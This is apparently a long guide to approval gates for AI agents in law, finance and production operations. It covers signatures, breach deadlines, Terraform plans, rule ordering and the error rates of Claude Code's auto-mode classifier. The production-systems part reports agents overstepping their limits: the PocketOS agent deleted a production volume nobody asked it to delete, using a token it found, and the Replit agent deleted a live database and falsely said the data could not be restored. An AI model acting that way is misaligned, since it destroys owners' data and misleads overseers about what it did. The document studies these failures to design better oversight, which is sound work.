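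The usual reply is that liability makes people check before they sign. In 1989, the Supreme Court thought it at least arguable that lawyers would take more care if the penalty fell on them alone. Justice Marshall, dissenting, expected that penalizing firms would encourage them to monitor their lawyers. Neither the Court nor Marshall cited any measurement of these effects.

Later cases offer little evidence that sanctions deter lawyers. By Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by 12 October, despite the publicity that *Mata* received. Lawyers were also using AI more, so the rise doesn't prove that sanctions failed. But in the New York case about the shared court account, the filings continued after a $10,000 penalty and a referral for discipline. Charlotin attributes this year's decline largely to technology, not to more careful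 lawyers.

The objection is therefore right about accuracy, but a firm still can't drop the signature, because the law requires it and the judge can see from it whom to question. The firm can refuse to treat the signature as evidence that someone checked the brief. The gate can hold the brief until the lawyer has opened each cited opinion and recorded whether it supports the argument. This won't force anyone to read carefully, but it makes it harder to sign without looking and leaves a record.

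Courts disagree about whether to require a statement beyond the signature. A recent change to one state's court rules, described by UNC Law Library, requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule on certifying AI use but did not adopt it. An extra certificate, like the signature, does little good if nobody checks the filing.

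### Officers' certifications

Company reports have a stricter signature rule than court briefs. Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must each certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls.

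SEC rules bar an officer from having someone else sign the certification under a power of attorney. An agent should therefore never apply the finance chief's signature, even if the finance chief tells it to. It can assemble the report, compare the figures with the ledger and send the certification to the finance chief to sign.

A finance chief can't recheck every ledger entry, so their certification of the figures depends on the controls used to produce them. If an agent posts entries, its approval gate becomes one of those controls. Suppose the agent posted 40,000 entries in a quarter and the log shows that 12 large ones ran without the approval company policy requires. Before signing, the finance chief needs to know about those 12 and why the gate didn't stop them.

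### Suspicious activity reports

A US bank must generally report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. A common form of evasion is structuring, in which a customer splits a large cash deposit into several smaller ones to stay below the $10,000 level that triggers a separate report. The bank must file its report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

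In the US, the duty to report suspicious activity falls on the bank and doesn't depend on a personal signature. In the UK, regulated firms appoint a nominated officer who receives internal reports and decides whether to pass them on. In both countries, a person should usually decide whether to report, because suspicion is a judgement about what a customer was probably doing. The bank can correct a report later, but investigators may already have acted on it. Reporting every alert would make the useful reports harder to find and put innocent customers' details in police files.

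Hsu and colleagues give an example of how to limit an agent that works on such alerts. The agent in their example serves a bank's retail business and handles only alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds.

| The agent may do alone | An analyst must approve | Outside the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read case data and transaction histories | The outcome of every alert | Make a regulatory filing |
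| Look up policy and guidance on typical schemes | | Close a case |
| Draft a narrative of what happened | | Notify a customer or contact a third party |
| Recommend an outcome | | Freeze an account |
| | | Share customer data outside the case |

After approving a recommendation, the analyst closes the case or arranges the report without the agent. The profile is valid for one month, or less if the setup changes materially. It does not cover terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, trade-based money laundering or complex shell companies. A single invented fact in a draft narrative counts as a failure, even if the agent performs well on average.

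The ban on freezing accounts is sensible here because the bank must not reveal a suspicious activity report to the customer, and a sudden freeze could alert a launderer. A fraud-prevention agent may need the power to freeze accounts, so the two agents should have separate permissions.

The profile's weak point is the recommendation to dismiss an alert. Hsu and colleagues rate recommendations as fully reversible, which is true as long as the analyst considers them seriously. If the analyst accepts them all by reflex, the agent in effect decides which alerts are dismissed, and a wrongly dismissed alert produces no report that anyone outside the bank could question.

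### Deadlines

If nobody answers an approval request, software can normally stop the action with little harm. But if the action has a legal deadline, stopping may break the law. For example, Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A late notice must explain the delay.

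Suppose a company learns of a breach at 6 p.m. on Friday. Its agent drafts the notice within an hour and sends it for approval to the privacy officer, who has just left on holiday. If the request waits in that one inbox until Tuesday, the company misses the deadline. It would also miss the deadline if it followed IMDA's advice to deny requests by default when nobody can be reached.

The company should instead name a deputy in advance and request approval as soon as it knows of the breach. If the privacy officer has not answered by 10 p.m., the request goes to the deputy, and on Saturday morning to a director. Suppose each has a 90% chance of answering in time and their absences are unrelated. The chance that nobody answers then falls from 1 in 10 with one approver to 1 in 1,000 with three. It is much higher if their absences are related, for example because all three are at the same conference.

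The GDPR lets organisations provide the information in a breach notice in phases, so the approver can release a short account on Saturday and add the number of affected people later. European regulators have said there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Since the GDPR doesn't require a particular person to sign, the privacy officer could also authorise the agent in advance to send a short standard notice if nobody has answered by noon on Monday.

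This shouldn't extend to messages to the people whose data leaked. A premature notice to a regulator wastes some time and causes some embarrassment, but a mistaken warning to 50,000 customers could lead many of them to cancel bank cards needlessly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying regulators to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches. That would leave more time for approval, but an absent approver could still miss the deadline.

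A party in a US federal civil case who doesn't answer a request to admit a fact within 30 days generally admits it. If an agent's draft denial is still waiting for a lawyer's approval when the deadline passes, the effect is the same as if the lawyer had approved an admission.

Court deadlines tempt people to sign without checking. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had breached conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge sanctioned only the other two, but a lawyer can't count on such leniency.

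The agent should schedule its work so that a lawyer has time to check the citations before the filing deadline. At five minutes each, 60 citations take five hours to check, and corrections add to that. The agent should deliver the draft at least a day before the deadline. If the draft arrives late, the lawyer can ask the court for an extension or remove the arguments whose citations nobody has checked.

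### Contracts and promises to customers

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, provides for contracts made by software. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond without review by a person, which is broad enough to cover today's AI agents. Two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it or reviewed the terms.

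The Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The Act doesn't make the software a legal person. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages amount to an agreement and what its terms are.

The Act gives some relief for mistakes, mainly to people who deal with a company's electronic agent. Someone who mistakenly orders 100 printers instead of 10 may be able to cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. A company whose agent quotes too low a price has no such right and has to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps most when the buyer should have noticed the error.

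Since the law may not require anyone to read the contract, the company has to set its own limits. It could let a purchasing agent accept its standard terms for orders up to $10,000, but require a lawyer to review any change to liability, duration or exclusivity. The approval check also has to cover the agent's messages, because an email saying "we agree" may bind the company before anyone signs. The company can lower this risk by telling the other side at the start that only a signed document will bind it.

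A company can be liable for what its software writes even without a new contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to the page it linked to, they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip, but Air Canada refused.

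In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, after finding that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but companies elsewhere would be unwise to rely on that argument.

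Having a person approve every reply would be a poor remedy. A C$20 review that caught every error would be worth its cost only if more than about 1 in 41 replies led to a C$812 loss. It is cheaper to have the agent quote the current policy and escalate any request for an exception. But if 5,000 customers relied on the same wrong standard answer and each won C$812, the airline would owe about C$4 million. Someone should therefore check the standard answers before the agent uses them and again whenever the policy changes.

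### Usual outcomes for legal actions

The outcomes below assume US law unless the row lists another jurisdiction. A company can set stricter rules. Under the alert-triage profile, for example, the agent cannot file a report even after approval.

| Action | Usual outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a brief, contract or report | Allow, in approved tools | Nobody's rights change, and a person can discard the draft |
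| File a brief | Escalate to the lawyer who signs | The signer must make a reasonable inquiry |
| Serve a complaint | Escalate to the lawyer | Service starts the defendant's time to answer |
| Admit a fact or give up a defence | Escalate to the lawyer, who consults the client | The court may refuse to let the party take it back |
| Accept a settlement | Escalate to the client, through the lawyer | The decision belongs to the client |
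| Sign an officer's certification | Block | The officer must sign personally |
| File a suspicious activity report | Escalate to the compliance officer | Someone has to judge whether the activity is suspicious |
| Tell a customer about such a report | Block | The law forbids it |
| Notify an EU authority of a data breach | Escalate, with a deputy and a time limit | A late notice may break the law |
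| Accept standard contract terms within a set limit | Allow | Someone with authority has already approved the terms |
| Accept changed liability terms | Escalate to a lawyer | The possible loss may far exceed the price |
| Quote the current refund policy | Allow | The company has already approved the answer |
| Promise an exception to the policy | Escalate to a manager | The company may have to honour the promise |

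## Changes to production systems

Production means the computer systems that customers use. Before engineers change production, they usually try the change in staging, a copy of the system for testing. An agent can restart a server or delete a database in either place, and the two commands may differ only in a name or a number. If the agent confuses them, a test meant for staging can cause an outage in production.

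Separate credentials keep staging and production apart. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to prove that it may do something, and any program that holds a token can use it. An agent that can obtain only staging credentials can't change production, even if it badly misreads its task.

### Computing a change and applying it

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. To add a server, an engineer edits a file, and a tool such as Terraform changes the live system to match. Terraform first compares the files with the existing system and makes a plan, which lists everything it would create, change or destroy. In a second step, it applies the plan.

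Companies usually require approval between planning a change and applying it. The agent can edit files and compute plans freely, because a plan doesn't change the production system, and a person approves the plan before it takes effect. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, but the apply fails if Terraform's record of the system has changed in the meantime. Manual changes to the system don't alter that record, so after a long wait the approval process should compute a new plan and compare it with the saved one.

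A plan can show effects that aren't obvious from the edit. Correcting one word in a database's name can make Terraform destroy the database and create an empty one, because some databases can't be renamed. Software can search the plan for such cases. It might allow plans that only change labels and send a person any plan that destroys or replaces something that holds data, so the approver doesn't have to spot one deletion among 200 lines.

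Requiring approval doesn't help if the agent can make the same change another way. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an advisory review can record a rejection without blocking the action. Separate software that accepts only approved plans should therefore hold the credentials for applying them, and the agent should have no access to those credentials.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

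IT departments have long sorted changes into three classes. A standard change, such as replacing a failed web server with an identical one, is low in risk and follows a written procedure approved in advance. A normal change needs its own risk assessment and approval. An emergency change is too urgent for the normal process, for example because a service is down or an attacker is inside the network.

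A gate can allow standard changes and escalate normal ones. It should escalate emergency changes to one on-call engineer who can decide within minutes, with a fuller review afterwards. None of these classes covers changes the gate should block, so the company has to list forbidden changes separately.

An agent should not classify its own changes, because it could call one an emergency to get quicker approval. For emergency changes, the approval gate can require an open incident declared by a person or the monitoring software. The gate should also check that a standard change still meets the conditions of its procedure. For example, restarting a server is usually routine but may corrupt data while someone is moving the database.

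Railway, which hosts other companies' applications, had to make emergency changes in October 2026. Its engineers noticed an intruder at 13:58 UTC on 20 October, six and a half hours after the first exploit, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The intruder obtained and decrypted secrets from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) describes how Railway paused builds and deployments and invalidated tokens created before the incident.

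Invalidating customers' tokens breaks the applications that use them, so such a change would normally deserve days of planning. During a break-in, though, each hour of planning gives the intruder another hour to use stolen tokens. A company can decide in advance which such changes the engineer on call may approve alone, and an agent can keep the list of affected tokens ready.

### The PocketOS deletion

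On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, as Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports. Railway hosted the database. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

By Crane's account, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's software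 deleted the volume and its attached backups in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the deletion ran immediately. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.

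Before Railway recovered the database, Crane published an account saying that his newest recoverable backup was three months old and that customers had lost their recent bookings. Abdelwahab says the backups had only appeared to be unavailable, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. His customers still had to work without their records for more than 30 hours, and some had people waiting at the counter for cars.

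Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab replied that a customer could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. These limits control where a token works, but he doesn't describe any that would let an ordinary token change domains and nothing else. A token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

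| Step | Source | Control that could have stopped the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in staging | Crane | A staging machine with no route to production |
| It decides to delete a volume | Crane, and Railway agrees that nobody asked for it | A gate that holds deletions nobody requested |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Crane and Railway | No production tokens in files the agent can read |
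| Railway accepts the token | Crane and Railway | A token valid only for domain settings |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Crane and Railway | Approval at Railway's end, or delayed deletion |
| The attached backups disappear | Crane, while Railway says they only looked unavailable | A copy in a separate account |

The table leaves out written instructions because PocketOS already had them. According to Crane, the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

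The location of the approval gate would also have mattered. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex have their own gates, but the deletion was an ordinary web request sent from the command line. A gate that checked only the tool's name would not have distinguished it from the hundreds of other commands an agent runs each day. Railway could recognise the request as a deletion whichever program had sent it.

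### What an approver would have known

If an approval gate had sent the deletion to Crane, he would have seen a web address and a volume ID beginning with 3d2c42fb, from an agent he believed was working in staging. He didn't know that the token could delete production data, so he might well have assumed that the volume belonged to staging.

It isn't clear whether staging and production shared the volume. The only hint that they did is the agent's later statement that it had not checked whether the volume was shared, and a model's explanation after the event is not a record of how it made the decision. Railway describes the disk only as a production volume. Crane could still have refused to delete the disk without knowing whether it was shared, but only if he had stopped to think that deleting a disk is a strange way to repair mismatched credentials.

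A person had made the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), a Railway customer, describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached to it at the same location. The customer used the same API call to delete one of them, which turned out to hold the production data. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

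This customer knew what the command did but not which volume held the data. An approver needs to know that, so the request should name the environment, the service that uses the volume, the time of the last write and the newest backup held elsewhere. Software can look these up in seconds. Showing the approver that an application had written to the disk two seconds earlier would probably have prevented both deletions.

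In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. By his account, he had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent was already working on the live database, so it didn't have to search for a token. Replit's remedies included separate databases for development and production, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

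The Replit agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he could. The information about reversibility in an approval request should therefore never come from the agent. In the PocketOS case, the agent instead underestimated the damage, which it assumed would stay in staging.

### Agents that guess the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which measures how often agents make this kind of guess. The benchmark has 69 families of operations tasks, such as rolling back a release or deleting an expired file, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each task has 32 versions, which combine four levels of clarity about the intention, four about the target and two levels of blast radius. The system and the correct action stay the same across the versions, so any difference in behaviour comes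 from the wording. Software compares the system before and after each run.

In a test of five combinations of model and coding tool with confirmation switched off, the agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Counting only the runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%.

The second range is more useful for comparing agents. DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode tool and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code each crossed a boundary in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in about 48%, so DeepSeek-v4 did damage more often. Haiku asked the user a question in 44.5% of its runs.

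How precisely the request named its target had the largest effect. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of runs in which the agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. The agents went ahead almost as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs), where a mistake could affect more, as on contained ones (65.5%). A company that relies on agents like these to ask before making a dangerous change would get little protection.

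The type of system also mattered. Agents exceeded the scope of the task in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on work such as closing issues, cleaning up build files or changing dependencies. The share rose to 59.8% for deployments and network traffic, and to 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues explain that these changes go through shared settings, so an edit meant for one service affects others. They recommend keeping a person involved in such changes.

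The exact figures need some caution. By the paper's definitions, the safe runs, the runs that crossed a boundary and the runs with no result should add up to 100%, but in the published table they add up to between 115% and 121%. The models are also older or smaller than the best ones now available. Still, the effect of a vague target is so large that neither problem is likely to explain it. A remedy takes little work. Before asking for approval, the gate can replace "the old database" with the exact name of the object the command would change.

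### Making wrong changes recoverable

A company can often reduce the loss from a wrong change enough that requiring approval costs more than it saves. Suppose one in 500 of an agent's deletions is wrong, each wrong deletion costs $200,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of them. A review then saves $320 on average and costs $20. If the company can restore the data within an hour for $500, a review saves only 80 cents on average, so the agent can delete the data without approval.

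Delaying a deletion is one way to make it reversible. Railway (2026) now keeps a volume for 48 hours after it is deleted through the API, as it already did for deletions through the dashboard. The data survive, but the application still goes down because nothing can use the volume during that time, according to a reply in the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. To restore the volume, an administrator has to follow a link in an email.

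The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. If it had involved an archive that nobody opens at weekends, a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday. A week would be safer for such data, and the agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the bin.

Backups protect against more kinds of error, including wrong changes to individual records, as long as the agent can't access the backups. If a backup is in the same account as the original data, the same token can give the agent access to both. Jarmak therefore advises keeping the means of recovery where a failure can't affect them.

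The company can only restore data from backups it hasn't yet deleted. Railway's *Backups* describes daily backups kept for 6 days and weekly ones kept for 27 days. If an agent corrupts some prices and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup contains the wrong prices. The newest good backup is then a weekly one, made up to a week before the error. Someone should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

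Engineers use gradual rollout for new software and settings. They send a small share of traffic to the new version, and automatic rollback restores the old one if errors rise. Suppose a service handles 600,000 requests an hour and a faulty version fails on 10% of the requests it receives. If all traffic goes to the new version and the team needs half an hour to react, 30,000 requests fail. If 1% of traffic goes to it and automatic rollback restores the old version after ten minutes, 100 fail.

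Automatic rollback reacts only to faults that the monitoring detects. A version that charges customers twice may produce no errors, and restoring the old version doesn't refund anyone or bring back a deleted database column. Engineers therefore replace a column in stages, adding the new one, copying the data, switching the application over and deleting the old one weeks later. An agent could carry out the early stages alone and leave the final deletion to a person.

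Narrow credentials also limit the loss by making some wrong actions impossible. The best token for an agent covers one environment and a few operations and expires when the task ends. Narrow tokens take more work to set up, so people in a hurry create broad ones. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest option on Railway produced a token with more access than the work required.

### What approvals have achieved in software

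Approval by people outside the team has a poor record in software. DORA, a research group now part of Google that surveys software teams, reported in 2019 that companies with heavy approval processes, such as an outside board, were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. It found no evidence that these processes were associated with fewer failed changes. The surveys predate AI agents and show only a correlation, and companies may add approvals because their systems are fragile. But the result is plausible, because a board that meets once a week to consider forty changes knows little about any of them. DORA favoured review by a colleague on the team, combined with automatic tests.

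In December 2025, an incident involving an AI agent interrupted a cost-reporting service at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Amazon's stated cause and its remedy both concern access, which suggests that narrower permissions might have prevented the incident without a reviewer.

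In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers at Amazon's retail business would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false, so the rule is not a confirmed precedent. The company also says that only one of the recent outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. In a case like that, review by a senior engineer would have helped only if the reviewer knew the wiki was wrong.

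Meta lets software approve many changes to its code. Its reviewers could no longer keep up because the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly through AI agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase.

RADAR first checks a change from an AI agent against fixed exclusions, such as code that affects financial reporting. A risk model then ranks the change against others by how likely it is to cause an incident. For most agent tasks, the change must be among the safest 20% to qualify, but for tasks with a strong record, it can be among the safest 50%. Finally, a language model reads the code and must find only safe types of change, rating its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. An approved change is applied after a delay,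 during which a person can still reject it.

Meta's main code-editing agent works from prepared instructions for each type of task. A type qualifies only if it has enough past changes to judge, few reversals and no production incidents in the previous 60 days. A daily limit caps the number of changes. In change management terms, a type of task starts as a normal change and becomes a standard one once its record is good enough.

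Engineers had to reverse RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Much of the difference could come from selection, because RADAR takes the safer changes and leaves the riskier ones to people. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Before any review, the flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident. Comparing RADAR's changes with the others therefore can't show that software reviews better than people do.

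Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They say that safety did not worsen when Meta raised one risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but they report only rates that combine the periods before and after. Still, the results show that a large company can let many low-risk changes through without human review and see few incidents among them. Experts who examined the incidents apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

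### Usual outcomes for operations

The outcomes below assume that the agent has a valid task, that the gate has identified the exact target and that there is no emergency.

| Action | Usual outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one of several identical servers | Allow, one at a time | The others carry the traffic |
| Restart the only database server | Escalate | Every application that uses it stops |
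| Add servers | Allow, up to a spending limit | Anyone can remove them again |
| Remove servers | Allow down to a fixed minimum | Too few servers can cause an outage |
| Add an empty column to a database | Allow after a successful test on a full-size copy | Existing data stay as they are, but a large table may lock during the change |
| Delete or convert a column | Escalate | Restoring the old software doesn't restore the data |
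| Give a person access to production | Escalate to the system's owner | The owner knows whether the person needs it |
| Extend the agent's own access | Block | The agent could remove its other limits |
| Block one suspicious address in the firewall | Allow for an hour | A mistake affects few users and ends by itself |
| Open a database to the internet | Escalate, or block if it holds customer data | Attackers may find it within minutes |
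| Delete temporary files that the agent created | Allow | Nobody else depends on them |
| Delete a production volume | Escalate, even with delayed deletion | The application stops at once |
| Delete backups before their expiry date | Block | They are the remedy for other mistakes |
| Create a new password or key for a service | Allow | The old one continues to work |
| Disable the old password or key | Escalate unless logs show that nobody uses it | Any program that still uses it will fail |

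The last two rows make up secret rotation, the regular replacement of passwords and keys. An agent that stops after the first step leaves the old secret valid. For example, Datta warns customers of the database company Prisma that a new connection string does not disable the old one. After a leak, disabling the old secret takes priority, so it should go through the gate as an emergency change.

### Industrial control systems

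Power stations, waterworks and factories use operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Many of the methods for making software changes recoverable fail there, because restoring a pump's old settings doesn't bring back water that has already reached people's homes.

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions and hold the plant's operator responsible for safety. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent connection into the plant. An agent in such a design can read data and make recommendations but cannot change settings.

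At a waterworks, an agent could use outside data to predict a rise in demand and recommend a higher dose of chlorine. An operator would compare the recommendation with on-site readings and enter the new dose. A separate controller would enforce a maximum that neither the agent nor the operator could exceed from the control room. The agent should not be able to change that maximum or silence an alarm, even with the operator's approval.

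Some dangers develop too quickly for human approval. If the pressure in a boiler rises within seconds, a safety valve or an independent shutdown system has to act automatically. Engineers can test these devices against known limits more thoroughly than they can test a language model. The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. An operator who has lost that skill has little basis for refusing an agent's request, so staff at plants that use these agents need regular practice working without them.

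## How rules, reviewer models and agents choose what to escalate

After a company decides which actions need approval, software has to apply that decision to each tool call. Fixed rules compare the tool, the target and the amount with a list. A reviewer model checks whether the proposed action fits the user's request. The company can also rely on the agent to decide when to ask for approval. Most companies will need a combination, because fixed rules cannot interpret context, reviewer models make mistakes, and an agent that checks itself repeats its own errors.

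### Fixed rules

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same action and needs almost no computation. If a rule allows payments up to €10,000 to accounts on file, an auditor can test it with a payment of €10,001 and know what will happen. But the rule will also allow a €9,000 payment for goods nobody ordered, unless someone added a condition to prevent it.

When two rules match the same action, the result depends on which rule the software applies first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies deny rules first, then rules that require a person's approval, then allow rules. According to Anthropic, the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. Docker's agent software applies allow rules before approval rules. Suppose one rule allows payments to accounts on file and another requires approval above €10,000. A €50,000 payment to an account on file would need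 a person's approval under Claude Code's order but would run without it under Docker's.

Rules work best on separate fields, such as an account number or an amount. Anthropic warns that rules about the text of a command are fragile. For example, a rule that allows downloads from GitHub addresses starting with "http://" doesn't match the same addresses starting with "https://". But a Claude Code rule about a field doesn't match a call that leaves the field out. If a payment system assumes US dollars when a call names no currency, the gate should set the currency to dollars before it applies a rule on dollar payments.

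### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a control

A company can write "ask before you delete anything" in the agent's prompt. This instruction makes the model less likely to propose a deletion, but it can't block one that the model proposes anyway. PocketOS had such an instruction when its agent deleted the production volume. In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, so they hold whatever the model proposes.

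*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses both guidance and an approval gate. The system adds guidance to a tool's description, which the model may or may not follow. It also scans the code the agent has written, and if the code calls a sensitive tool, the approval gate pauses the system until someone approves.

An instruction can also be lost when a session grows too long for the model to process and the software shortens the earlier conversation. If a user has told Claude Code not to publish any changes, its reviewer model treats this as a reason to block them. The reviewer rereads the conversation at every check, so Anthropic warns that the boundary is lost if the shortening removes the user's message, and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad proposals the gate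 has to catch.

### The agent's own judgement

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval needs no second model, and it has more context than any other check. For example, it may have found two contracts with different account numbers, which a rule based on amounts would miss.

The weakness of letting an agent decide when to ask for approval is that it relies on the same understanding that led it to propose the action. If it wrongly believes it is working in staging, it will rate a deletion as harmless for the same reason it proposed it. In one incident described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

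Training can add to the problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI gives approval decisions to a separate agent because the main agent's training rewards finishing the user's task. This creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also differ widely in how readily they escalate. Product settings change this further. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

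A company can still use the agent's judgement safely if that judgement can only add holds, not remove them. If the agent asks for approval of a payment that the rules allow, the gate passes the request to a person, but it ignores any claim by the agent that a payment needs no approval. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach. The server looks up the policy and the risk level itself and doesn't accept the model's statements about them.

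### The usual order of checks

The gate should start with the checks that are cheapest and most certain:

1. Deny rules block forbidden actions. Rules for mandatory approval send other actions straight to the person who must decide.
2. Narrow allow rules let routine actions run.
3. A reviewer model judges the actions that no rule has settled.
4. A person decides what the reviewer model cannot settle.

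In this order, no later check can overturn a prohibition. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) builds the same property into the list of tools an agent can use. The server first removes every tool that the company's fixed policy forbids, then removes those that don't fit the session's purpose. The second step never receives the forbidden tools, so it cannot restore them.

Suppose an accounts department receives an invoice for €6,000, but the purchase order is for €5,600. A reviewer model could read the contract, find that it lets the supplier add delivery charges, and allow the payment. An invoice that lists a new bank account should go straight to a clerk, who can phone the supplier.

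The allow rules have to be narrow because whatever they match never reaches the reviewer model. Users often write broad ones to avoid interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete files or send data, so this rule allows nearly everything. Claude Code suspends such rules when auto mode starts. Even a narrow rule for one command can let a destructive option through, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer model, which adds a short wait for each.

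A reviewer model also changes which actions are worth a person's time. Suppose a clerk's $20 check of a large payment prevents an expected loss of $40. If a reviewer model has already caught 83% of the errors, the same check prevents a loss of only $6.80, which is less than it costs. This assumes the clerk is equally good at finding the errors the model missed, which is doubtful for a well-forged invoice. When a bank account has changed, the model has little evidence to assess, so the clerk's phone call to confirm the change keeps most of its value.

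### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a reviewer model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, replaces the user who would otherwise approve each command. Most read-only actions and edits to project files skip the classifier, since developers can inspect the edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier unless a rule already allows or blocks them.

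The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same input before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
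| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless holds but lets more dangerous actions through. In the 52 real cases, the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

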